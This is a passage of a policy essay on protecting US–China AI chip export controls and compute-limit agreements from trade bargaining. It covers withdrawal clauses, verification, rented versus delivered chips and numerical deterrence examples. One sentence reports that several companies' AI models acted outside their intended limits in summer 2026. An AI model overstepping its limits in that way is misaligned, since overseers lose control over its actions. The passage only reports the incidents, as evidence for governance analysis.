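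The department used this freedom in January 2026, without a vote in Congress. It had presumed that it would refuse applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China, and it now began to judge each case separately. The new rule capped shipments at half of each chip's American sales. According to Khawam, that could still give China nearly 900,000 chips of the H200's power, about twice what its own factories were expected to make that year.

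Some members of Congress had already tried to take back part of this power. In October 2025 the Senate voted 77 to 20 for a defence bill that included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers first (Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025)). The White House and Nvidia lobbied against the measure, and the final bill omitted it. A stricter House draft, U.S. Congress' *No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act of 2025* (2025), would have banned sales of advanced AI chips to China unless Congress approved them.

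The main proposal since then has been the AI OVERWATCH Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, and Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, introduced another in April (FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026)). The committee's version would require the Commerce Department to refuse every licence to sell China chips more powerful than the H200, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. For chips of the H200's class, the department would have to notify Congress 30 days before approving a licence, and Congress could block the sale with a joint resolution.

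Notifying Congress of chip sales could matter even if Congress never blocked one. The original text of the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would require the department to name the buyer and the number of chips, and to certify that the sale would not help China's military or reduce the American lead in computing power. An administration that had traded a licence for soybean purchases would need an official to sign that certification. Two congressional committees would also learn of approvals that the public can now detect only from later sales.

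The procedure would rarely block anything. It copies the American law on arms sales, under which members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions against sales since the 1970s without stopping a sale. The president can veto a resolution, and then needs only 34 of the 100 senators to uphold the veto. Khawam argues that Congress has its real influence earlier, when the State Department consults committees in private and generally waits if a senior member objects. But that influence depends on the administration's goodwill, and in February 2025 the Trump administration went ahead with $8 billion of arms sales to Israel despite such an objection.

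By early December 2026 the chip bill was close to passing. On December 3 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed including a group of chip bills in the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed. The package Faisal describes would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, give Congress its 30-day window for other advanced chips, and cover Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad. Two companion bills deal with tracking exported chips and with chipmaking machines.

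A Brookings researcher says in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that the defence bill is a useful vehicle because Trump wants its military spending. Members of Congress are therefore using linkage at home to limit the president's use of it abroad, which exposes their own measures to bargaining. An advocate of the bills told Marketplace that at least a couple of them had as much as a 65% chance of passing, and expected concessions along the way. Negotiators had already softened the bill on chipmaking machines. An earlier draft banned companies such as the Dutch firm ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, while the later version would let them do so with American permission.

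If the package becomes law, Trump could not offer Blackwell chips to Xi during the ban, and he could truthfully say so when China asked. But if the 18 months began at the end of December 2026, the ban could lapse in mid-2028, more than six months before his term ends. China would then know how long it might have to wait. The H200 would remain tradeable, with more paperwork. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) says the bill writes the administration's existing controls into law, and Trump had already kept Blackwell out of his 2025 discussion with Xi, so the law would mostly protect the ban against a later change of mind.

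That protection is valuable because intentions change. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that standard signalling models give each state fixed aims, whereas real governments change their personnel and officials change their minds. A rival can therefore infer little about the next president's intentions from a sincere promise by the current one. A statute stays in force until Congress changes it or it expires.

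### Withdrawal clauses

Many arms treaties allow a party to leave only for certain reasons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bans most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, a party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and say what those events are. A party would struggle to justify withdrawing over a tariff dispute under this wording.

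The notice period gives other governments time to offer a solution or prepare a response, and the written explanation lets them challenge the stated reasons. When North Korea gave notice in March 1993, complaining partly about American military exercises, the United States, Britain and Russia publicly questioned whether its reasons related to the treaty's subject.

But the party that wants to leave decides whether the events qualify, and it can usually find a connection. In 2023 Putin could point to Ukrainian drone attacks on Russia's nuclear bomber bases, which were closely related to nuclear arms. North Korea also got around the notice period. It suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was resuming the old notice and would be out of the treaty the next day.

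A government can avoid a treaty's withdrawal clause by suspending its participation without leaving. New START allowed withdrawal only with three months' notice and in response to events related to the treaty's subject, but it had no comparable procedure for suspension. By suspending, Russia stopped cooperating without waiting three months, kept the option of returning, and gave the United States no formal release from the limits on its own forces. Withdrawal would have been slower and worse for Russia.

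Drafters could close this gap by treating a refusal of inspections as a breach that triggers a fixed response, whatever the government calls the refusal. They could also require the same notice for suspension as for withdrawal. But stricter terms may put governments off signing, since many will accept a limit on their most powerful weapons or technologies only if they can leave in an emergency. Having to give public reasons also deters a government only if somebody punishes it for bad ones. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit.

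### Penalties in kind

A penalty in kind takes away something closely connected with the broken rule. If the penalty is fixed beforehand, a government knows what it would lose by breaking the rule and cannot hold out for a better offer. The Montreal Protocol's ban on trading CFCs with non-members is the best example, because enforcing it protected members' own CFC cuts. The WTO's limits on retaliation apply the same principle less strictly.

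A penalty closely related to the commitment can also be too weak. After Syria used chemical weapons and failed to cooperate with inspectors, the other members of the chemical weapons treaty suspended some of its rights under that treaty, Wasil and colleagues report. Losing a vote in an organisation matters little to a government that believes its survival depends on winning a civil war. Similarly, shutting a country out of a market hurts it only if it wants to buy there, and China's customs officers gave reason to doubt that China does when they blocked Nvidia's H200 chips.

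Patell and Guest also warn that if powerful AI produces very fast economic growth, sums that look enormous today may seem trivial later. For example, if the penalty for breaking a limit is fixed at 12 and the gain from cheating starts at 10 but rises by 20% a year, the gain reaches 14.4 after two years and the penalty no longer deters cheating. A penalty that cuts off the supply of chips would probably grow with the value of chips, so it should keep pace better than a fine.

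### More parties

Two governments can revise a bilateral deal whenever it suits both of them. If other countries rely on the same limit, the two governments must either get those countries' consent or break a promise to them. No single member of the Montreal Protocol could grant an exemption from the trade ban in return for a concession on another issue.

Extra parties can also keep an agreement going after one leaves, as they did for a year in the Iran deal, but only if its terms let it survive a departure. If any single departure ends the agreement, adding parties makes it more fragile. Suppose each party has an independent 5% chance of leaving in any year. Under that rule, an agreement between two countries has a 9.8% chance of collapsing that year, and one among five has a 22.6% chance. If the five instead agree that the deal ends only when at least two leave, the chance falls to 2.3%.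 Agreements on chips and AI are harder to protect this way because two countries matter so much more than the rest, and if either left, all the others might give up.

More members also means more vetoes. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which countries coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use technology, decides by consensus. According to Wasil and colleagues, critics accuse Russia of blocking updates to the arrangement's control lists. A government with that power could easily demand something unrelated in exchange for its vote.

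### Verification with its own budget and expiry date

Inspections are the easiest part of an agreement to stop, as New START showed, and losing them does the most damage if the limits depend on them. Negotiators can protect inspections by giving them a separate legal basis, their own funding and a later expiry date, so that inspectors keep their right to visit if a trade truce lapses.

The Iran deal let some of the monitoring outlast the limits on enrichment. Iran had also accepted ordinary IAEA inspections under the NPT long before the deal. When Iran ended the additional inspections in 2021, the NPT obligation remained, and inspectors continued to visit. They saw much less than before, but more than they would have if all their rights had come from the deal.

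The best example of separate funding is the monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty has never taken effect because several of the countries that must ratify it have not. Its members still pay yearly contributions for a worldwide network of stations to detect explosions, and the network detected every nuclear test North Korea has announced. Most of the stations are outside any given country being monitored, so that country cannot easily switch them off.

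Chip tracking could offer something similar for exports. The Chip Security Act, one of the bills attached to the defence bill, would make the Commerce Department require a way to tell whether exported AI chips have reached a forbidden destination. Since this would be American law, it would not lapse with a trade truce. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. On-site audits are only one option, and they would be "periodic", with no requirement for surprise visits. A company expecting an audit could move smuggled chips elsewhere first. The law would also cover only chips under American control, not those China makes for itself.

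An agreement's funding and duration cannot give inspectors access to a site if the government refuses to let them in. Iran kept the IAEA out of its bombed nuclear sites after June 2025, although its NPT obligations had not expired. Separate verification is also politically difficult, because a government may refuse to let foreigners see sensitive sites once the benefits it received in return have ended. Wasil and colleagues write that the United States rejected a proposed method for verifying the biological weapons treaty partly because it might expose companies' secrets.

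### A clause that keeps the limits if the bargain ends

Governments that have already tied a safety limit to trade can agree that the limit will survive the end of the trade deal. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party that uses a right to withdraw must leave the whole treaty unless the text says otherwise or the parties agree otherwise. Without a survival clause, a government that withdrew from a combined treaty over tariffs would therefore have to abandon the safety limits as well.

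Investment treaties often contain such clauses. The Energy Charter Treaty, for example, protects existing investments for 20 years after a country leaves, and investors brought claims against Italy after it left in 2016. But those investors could go to arbitration and try to seize assets if they won, whereas a government that loses the benefit of an AI limit has nobody to collect compensation on its behalf.

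The closest example in arms control is informal. The United States and the Soviet Union kept observing the 1972 freeze on missile launchers after it expired, and then the limits of an unratified treaty, because each expected the other to do the same. A written fallback might help governments in that position by making clear that neither has abandoned the limit. It might also require both to keep the limit for a minimum period, perhaps a year, while they seek a new agreement.

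A clause that keeps the AI limit in force even if a country breaks the trade terms weakens the deterrent against breaking them. A country can raise its tariffs knowing that it will keep the safety benefits. Its partner, which accepted the limit mainly in return for lower tariffs, is still bound by the limit but no longer gets the lower tariffs. That partner would be wise to ask for better terms before signing, or to refuse the clause.

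### What insulation takes away

The main objection to all these designs is that linkage may be the reason the agreement exists. In the earlier example, the weak AI limit held only because a breach would also have ended a valuable trade agreement, so the government would cheat if the two were fully insulated. South Korea might have stayed outside the Montreal Protocol for longer if its electronics exports had been safe, and Romania might have kept its education tax on emigrants if it had not feared losing normal tariff rates.

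This objection is strong, and probably decisive for a weak limit. But links don't have to work in both directions. Governments could agree that a breach of the AI limit would end their trade agreement, while a trade dispute would leave the limit in place.

Such a one-way link would have helped in the example where the trade agreement lost most of its value. With links in both directions, the government broke both commitments because breaking the trade agreement would have lost it the stronger AI limit anyway. With a one-way link, it would gain 8 by breaking the trade agreement alone and lose benefits worth 4, a net gain of 4. If it broke both, it would still gain 18 and lose benefits worth 16, a net gain of 2, so it would do better to keep the limit.

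On paper, the Iran deal had roughly this form, because it gave the United States no right to restore sanctions over a dispute about missiles. The United States restored them anyway, and Iran abandoned the nuclear limits. A one-way link cannot protect a limit that one party accepted mainly for what it received in return.

Governments can also choose rewards from the same field as the commitment. The IAEA helps its members with peaceful nuclear energy, and the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons treaty supports peaceful chemistry. Such benefits are smaller than access to the American market, but a trade dispute is less likely to interrupt them.

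### A rule that is hard to trade is hard to correct

Procedures that prevent a president from trading away a restriction also prevent him from correcting it. In a law for the 1999 fiscal year, Congress took control of commercial satellite exports away from the Commerce Department and classed the satellites with weapons, because it feared that technology was reaching China. It did not restore the president's power to reclassify them until January 2013. Jackson–Vanik continued to apply to Russia for an even longer period after it had achieved its purpose.

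Such rules would face a harder test in AI, because the chips and their uses change quickly. Khawam thinks a fixed ban reflects an assessment of the threat at one political moment, and can persist through inertia after the reasons for it have gone. He would prefer to extend the notice procedure to the most advanced chips, so that Congress could object to particular sales without banning all of them. Defenders of the ban can answer that a notice procedure has never blocked an arms sale, and that the present administration opposes the policy Congress wants to protect.

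An expiry date limits the damage from a bad rule, but a rival then knows how long to wait. The House committee's version of the OVERWATCH Act offers a more promising compromise. It would freeze the thresholds that define the restricted chips for at least two years after the administration sends Congress a national AI strategy. After that, the Commerce Department could revise them if other agencies agreed, Congress had 30 days' notice, and officials found no harm to national security. Under a similar procedure, a government could correct a technical mistake but would not be free to trade the rule for minerals.

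The official finding is the weak point because it can change with the politics, as Bessent's statements about the H20 did. Using outside technical reviewers or requiring the analysis to be published would make a reversal more embarrassing, though some of the evidence would have to stay secret.

### How much the cases prove

Fixed penalties in kind have the best evidence. South Korea joined the Montreal Protocol and the United States retreated on steel tariffs, each after a threat that the rules had authorised. The AI Act and Jackson–Vanik provide reasonable evidence that a legislature slows down trades that link a commitment to another issue, but there is much less evidence that a right to object would stop one. Separate verification has worked where monitors could operate from outside a country or under an older treaty.

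Narrow scope and extra parties have a mixed record, since neither kept the United States in the Iran deal. There is little evidence that tying withdrawal clauses to related events works, although any withdrawals they deterred would be impossible to count. The case for separate national agencies and fallback clauses still rests mainly on theory.

Even the better evidence falls well short of showing causation. The cases are famous, most involve the United States, and several were included because something went wrong. Governments also choose designs to suit the problem. The Montreal Protocol's members may have accepted a strict penalty because CFCs were becoming easy to replace, in which case cheap substitutes explain both the penalty and its success. Eight designs, each either present or absent, can be combined in 256 ways, and ten cases are too few to separate the effect of one design from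 the effects of the others.

A better test would start with a large set of agreements and failed negotiations on dangerous technologies, and would record the clauses in each before looking at how it ended. Poast did something close to this for military alliances by collecting the negotiations that produced no treaty. Nobody can do this for AI yet, because governments have signed too few agreements to compare.

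## What this means for agreements on computing power

No government has signed a compute agreement, but researchers have drafted one in detail. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt work on superintelligence. They define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They think the halt might have to last for decades, and they acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to sign such a treaty.

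### What the draft treaty would require

The draft limits training by counting floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is strict, since DeepSeek-V3, a model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The draft also restricts research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after two years of research a company could do with 10^24 FLOP what once took nine times as much.

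To enforce the limit, each government would have 120 days to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a declared facility. A group of 16 would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, so smaller groups could do little harm. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and monitoring would begin at the chip factories. If inspectors could not tell what a data centre was doing, its operators would have to switch the chips off. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, physical inspection could start immediately, but chips need better security before they can reliably report their own location.

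An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would run the coalition by consensus. It could order up to 20 inspections a year of suspected sites in any member country, with access within 24 hours. But either government could veto an inspection of its own sites or a finding that it had broken the treaty. The draft therefore relies partly on each country's intelligence services, and lets any member respond to credible evidence of a breach without waiting for the council. The United States and China would begin with enforcement linkage against each other, since the first responses the draft lists are trade restrictions and sanctions, with sabotage and military strikes as a last resort.

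The main incentive to join is access to AI chips. Members could make chips, own them and buy them from each other under supervision. They would normally refuse to sell them to outsiders, much as the Montreal Protocol's members refused to trade CFCs with non-members. Scher and colleagues also mention security benefits, and economic sanctions on countries that still refuse to join. Outsiders could rent chips in member countries, where inspectors would monitor their use, though the coalition could end this access too.

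The draft sets stricter rules for chipmaking machines than for chips. Selling the machines, even to another member, would require American and Chinese consent, because a country might join, build up its own chip industry and then leave. Scher and colleagues worry less about chips, which last only a few years.

### Leaving the agreement

Under the draft, a country could withdraw with 12 months' notice because of extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject. Before leaving, it would have to destroy or hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Other countries could still use force if it later tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues doubt that such rules are enough, because North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they suggest stronger options. For example, each government could hold a switch that permanently disables the other's chips,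 or both could put their main data centres in third countries that would seize them if either government left.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) prefers an easier exit. Finke assumes that NATO's members and China agree to limit training compute, that nobody can switch off anyone else's chips, and that some weaker countries stay outside. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Any member could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

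The short notice period protects members against outsiders. Finke imagines a non-signatory that acquires enough chips to match the leading countries and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so a member that had to wait a year to leave might fall behind. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Scher and colleagues want a longer period because they fear that a member would leave to race ahead.

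Finke expects signatories to press other countries to join. Once countries have signed, reputation would be their main reason to comply, and Finke notes that a good reputation is worth more if countries can still gain from trading with each other. Good trade relations might therefore support a compute limit even if no agreement formally links trade to the limit.

The drawback of the five-year term is its expiry date, which a treaty of unlimited duration would not have. Finke warns that companies and others could direct their lobbying at that date. Governments could also refuse to extend the limit until a partner lowered a tariff, and they would break no promise by doing so.

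### When the payment is chips

If China wanted something in return for signing, American chips would be an obvious offer, because the United States restricts their export and Chinese leaders have repeatedly asked for the restrictions to be eased. But offering chips is unusually risky because, unlike buying more Chinese exports, sending chips would help China break a limit on computing power.

In the earlier examples of the repeated game, the stronger AI limit had a gain from cheating, d, of 10 and a yearly loss afterwards, g, of 3. If future losses are worth four times the yearly figure, cheating would gain China 10 and lose it 12, so China would keep the limit. Now suppose the United States delivers a large number of chips to China in exchange for its signature. China could then train a forbidden model sooner, which would raise d to 14. The gain from cheating would then exceed the loss of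 12, and the limit would fail.

Linking the limit to a sound trade agreement, with a d of 8 and a g of 4, would rescue it, since China would gain 22 and lose 28 by breaking both agreements. But a limit that could have held on its own would then depend on trade, and if the yearly value of trade fell below 2.5, China would do better by breaking both.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason to expect chips to have this effect. It models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the follower secretly carried on, it would need 12 months to reach the point where the leader had stopped. With as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. These figures describe an illustrative scenario, and a real sale would probably close only part of the gap in compute.

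In Gan's model, the agreement also becomes harder to sustain over time, because both countries keep adding compute during the pause. After two years, the follower could catch up in 5.74 months. In the main example, after 18.9 months the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend that to 31.8 months, while doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the start. A payment in chips would shorten this period.

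Spreading chips across more countries also gives inspectors more to monitor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that export controls make monitoring easier by concentrating compute, so fewer governments have to cooperate. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists export controls, chip tracking and inspections among the mechanisms for enforcing an AI agreement. A government that relaxes its export controls to persuade another to sign therefore gives up part of the means of enforcing the agreement.

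### Delivered chips and rented ones

O'Keefe (2024) warns in *Chips for Peace* that a country could break an agreement and "still walk away with shared assets", such as compute and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Renting out computing power reduces this danger. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* suggests renting out chips in data centres in the US instead of exporting them. The owner could cut off a foreign customer within hours, and inspectors could reach the chips without permission from the customer's government.

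Suppose rented computing is worth 1 a year to China. A breach of the limit would end that access, so g rises from 3 to 4. The gain from cheating also rises slightly, to 11, because Chinese companies would keep the models they had already trained and what they had learned.

| What China receives for signing | Gain from cheating (d) | Yearly loss afterwards (g) | Weight of that loss | Limit without a trade link |
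|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 3 | 12 | Holds |
| Delivered chips | 14 | 3 | 12 | Fails |
| Rented computing | 11 | 4 | 16 | Holds |

The comparison slightly understates how well chip sales deter cheating, because chips wear out and a cheater would also lose future deliveries. If those deliveries were worth at least 0.5 a year, they would make up the shortfall of 2. But China would have to trust that they would arrive. If it saw a 50% chance each year that Washington would stop sales for reasons other than cheating, deliveries worth 0.5 a year would count for only about 0.3. Such doubts would be reasonable after the reversals over the H20 chip.

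The same doubts would make rented computing power less attractive. To work as an incentive, access has to be easy to withdraw over a breach of the AI limit and hard to withdraw for any other reason. American law does not currently ensure this, because officials decide each licence under the remote-access rule separately.

Kill switches would make delivered chips almost as easy to withdraw as rented ones, but a government that could disable its rival's data centres could also threaten to do so in a dispute over tariffs or territory. Giving control of the switches to an international agency would help only if neither government could veto their use against itself.

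### Should safety depend on access to chips?

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, want to keep the subjects separate. They would limit talks between the United States and China to regular exchanges between technical experts, with no bargaining. They reject letting China have more powerful chips in return for restraints on its open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. They also oppose using safety talks to hold back Chinese AI. The two countries would act in parallel, each adopting the measures it found useful for its own reasons. They point to the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, for which the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

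The main advantage of MacCarthy and Schonander's approach is that a country will keep a measure it wants anyway, even after any payment for it ends. The approach suits testing methods and incident reports, but not a compute limit, which each country accepts because the other does. MacCarthy and Schonander rule out restraint on those terms and would leave firm limits until the two sides had built some trust, so their plan is a way to begin talks rather than to reach a compute agreement.

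In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) is more concerned about Chinese suspicion. A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster had warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country. Offering chips in exchange for safety promises would strengthen that suspicion by suggesting that Washington's real interest was leverage. Thorbecke wants each side to see enough of the other's fears and precautions that neither uses the other as an excuse for recklessness.

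Recent accidents make such an exchange more natural. According to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, models from the Chinese company Moonshot, as well as from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, acted outside their intended limits in the summer of 2026. Each government therefore has something to learn from the other and needs no concession to listen. But leaving chips off the agenda does not settle China's complaint about export controls. China raised the controls at the Geneva talks anyway, and it could again withhold cooperation on safety until they were eased.

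Supporters of what Winter-Levy calls a strategy of leverage would openly use chips to bargain. In the narrow version, which O'Keefe and the analyst Lennart Heim favour, countries would receive chips in return only for adopting AI rules. They might have to report accidents, protect model weights from theft, check who uses their data centres and keep a register of chips. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule worked partly this way. Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that data-centre companies could exceed the rule's caps on chip exports only if they met strict security standards and reported extensively. In the broader version, Washington might ask for a military base, a vote at the United Nations or a smaller trade deficit.

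O'Keefe has the most developed plan for the narrow version. States would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits with other members, and together deny chips and cloud computing to countries that stayed out. Safety rules burden countries, especially those that did little to create the risk. Sharing the benefits would compensate them, as the Montreal Protocol's fund did. All members would have to meet the same safety standards, but O'Keefe expects countries to need different benefits, so a country could still hold out for a better offer.

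Chips are a strong inducement for countries that can't get good ones elsewhere, but Winter-Levy describes practical difficulties with using them this way. If Washington overestimates how badly a country needs American chips, it may drive that country towards Chinese suppliers. Negotiations also take time, and Microsoft complained of long delays in getting licences for its partnership with G42, an Emirati company. One industry source called giving each country its own allowance of chips a "trustometer", because every government would see how far Washington trusted it.

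Trading chip access for unrelated concessions also makes it less useful for securing safety commitments. A government that can get chips by offering a military base has less reason to accept inspections, and other governments will conclude that the inspections were never very important. If Washington wants chip access to support safety rules, it should not accept other concessions in exchange for it.

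*How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* proposes combining talks confined to safety with much tighter export controls. McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, thinks China will not accept or keep serious limits while it is only eight months behind the United States and believes it can catch up. Closing the loopholes in export controls could widen the American lead to 18 or 24 months. China would then have more to gain from an agreement that also limited American AI, and it would fear that superior American models would catch it cheating.

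Gan's model supports part of this argument, since a follower with less compute needs longer to catch up and is easier to deter. But a country with a two-year lead has less reason to limit itself, and McGuire expects any constraints on American AI to be modest. Patell and Guest raise a more serious worry, that a rival may consider a preventive attack if it thinks the United States is about to gain AI powerful enough to threaten its survival. Beijing would also connect the dialogue to the controls, whatever was on the agenda, because McGuire's stated purpose in tightening the controls is to change Beijing's position on safety.

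There is a better case for separating incident reports and testing methods from other issues than for linking them, because both countries need them and neither should have to make concessions to get them. A binding limit on compute may need an inducement. If China will accept only compute in return, renting it out on terms tied to the limit is much safer than shipping chips.

### A hypothetical agreement under strain

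Suppose the United States and China ban training runs above a threshold and station inspectors in each other's data centres. China may rent American computing power worth 1 a year, which the United States may stop only if China breaks the limit. A breach would also end a separate trade agreement with a d of 8 and a g of 4. The link runs one way, so a trade dispute would not release either country from the limit. Either country may withdraw because of events related to AI if it gives a year's notice, and both governments must consent to any change in the terms.

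| Clause | Tariff dispute | Taiwan crisis | Offer to buy an exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training limit | Holds | In serious danger | Gives way if both governments agree |
| Resident inspectors | Stay | Probably leave | Stay, but find no breach |
| Rented computing | Washington may cut it off | Washington probably cuts it off | Continues |
| One-way link to trade | Holds | Stops deterring | Does not apply |
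| Withdrawal rules | Hold | Give little protection | Do not apply |
| Consent of both governments | Prevents one-sided changes | Prevents one-sided changes | Gives no protection |

Suppose the United States raises some tariffs, and the yearly value of the trade agreement to China falls from 4 to 2.25. China still keeps the trade agreement, because it would gain 8 but lose 9 by breaking the agreement. It also keeps the compute limit, because it would gain 19 but lose 25 by breaking both.

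If the United States had instead compensated China with delivered chips, China would gain 22 and lose 21 by breaking both agreements. A tariff dispute too small to end the trade agreement on its own would therefore end both.

The clause on rented computing is most at risk, because an angry administration could cut off access within hours. China would then have the same incentives as if it had been offered nothing in return for agreeing, with 10 to gain by cheating and 12 to lose. It would still have reason to keep to the limit, but might be too angry to do so. Stopping chip deliveries would not have the same effect, because China would keep the chips it already had.

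If the two governments also copied the draft treaty's approval rule, a tariff dispute could spread another way. Chinese inspectors could withhold approval from medium-sized American training runs until the tariffs came down, and American inspectors could do the same to Chinese runs. The agreement would be safer if approval became automatic after a few weeks unless an inspector gave a technical reason to refuse.

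If China blockaded Taiwan and the United States responded with sanctions that ended the trade agreement and the rented computing, China could no longer lose either by cheating. The limit would then have to hold without those incentives. On the original figures it would, because China would gain 10 by cheating and lose 12.

But inspections might stop, as they did under New START, and China could then expect to cheat for longer before anyone noticed. A delay of about ten months would reduce the weight of its future losses from 12 to 10, and with any longer delay it would do better by cheating. Cameras and power meters inside the data centres might keep sending data after the inspectors left. China could disconnect them, but that would give the United States an early warning.

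Fear of war would do even more damage, because a government has little reason to protect an agreement it expects to lose soon. If China thought there was a 30% chance each year that war would end the agreement, its future losses from cheating would count for only 3.8. The margin is so narrow that even a 4% chance each year would make it cheat. A larger margin would help, but no clause can make a limit credible if the governments expect to fight each other within a few years.

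The withdrawal rules would give little protection. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, so either government could truthfully say a blockade was related to the agreement's subject. Either government could also suspend its participation without giving notice. The draft treaty's requirement to surrender chips before leaving looks especially weak here, since neither government would hand over its data centres during a military crisis.

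A government might offer something in return for an exemption. For example, if a Chinese company wanted to carry out one training run above the threshold, Beijing might offer three years of guaranteed rare-earth supplies in return for American consent. Neither government would be cheating, so the penalties for a breach would not apply.

Scher and colleagues think their draft would resist short-term pressure to weaken its limits, because the council can change them only by consensus. Consensus protects each government from a change that only the other wants, but it doesn't stop the two from agreeing to loosen a limit in exchange for something else. The draft also allows larger training runs for purposes such as medicine or safety testing, if the coalition's technical staff approve and neither government objects. Two governments that had already agreed on such an exchange might claim that a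 larger run served one of these purposes.

An equal-treatment clause would make exemptions harder to trade, because an exemption for one country's companies would automatically apply to the other's. Suppose a training run is worth 6 to China if no American company can match it but only 1 if American companies can, and China values the rare earths it would give up at 3. China would trade them for an exclusive exemption but not for a shared one.

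The clause would not stop two governments that both wanted a higher limit, and it might help them agree on one. Requiring Congress to approve exemptions or publishing an independent safety assessment would slow them down. The best protection would probably be to require the consent of the agreement's other signatories, because they would share the risk from the training run without receiving any of the rare earths.
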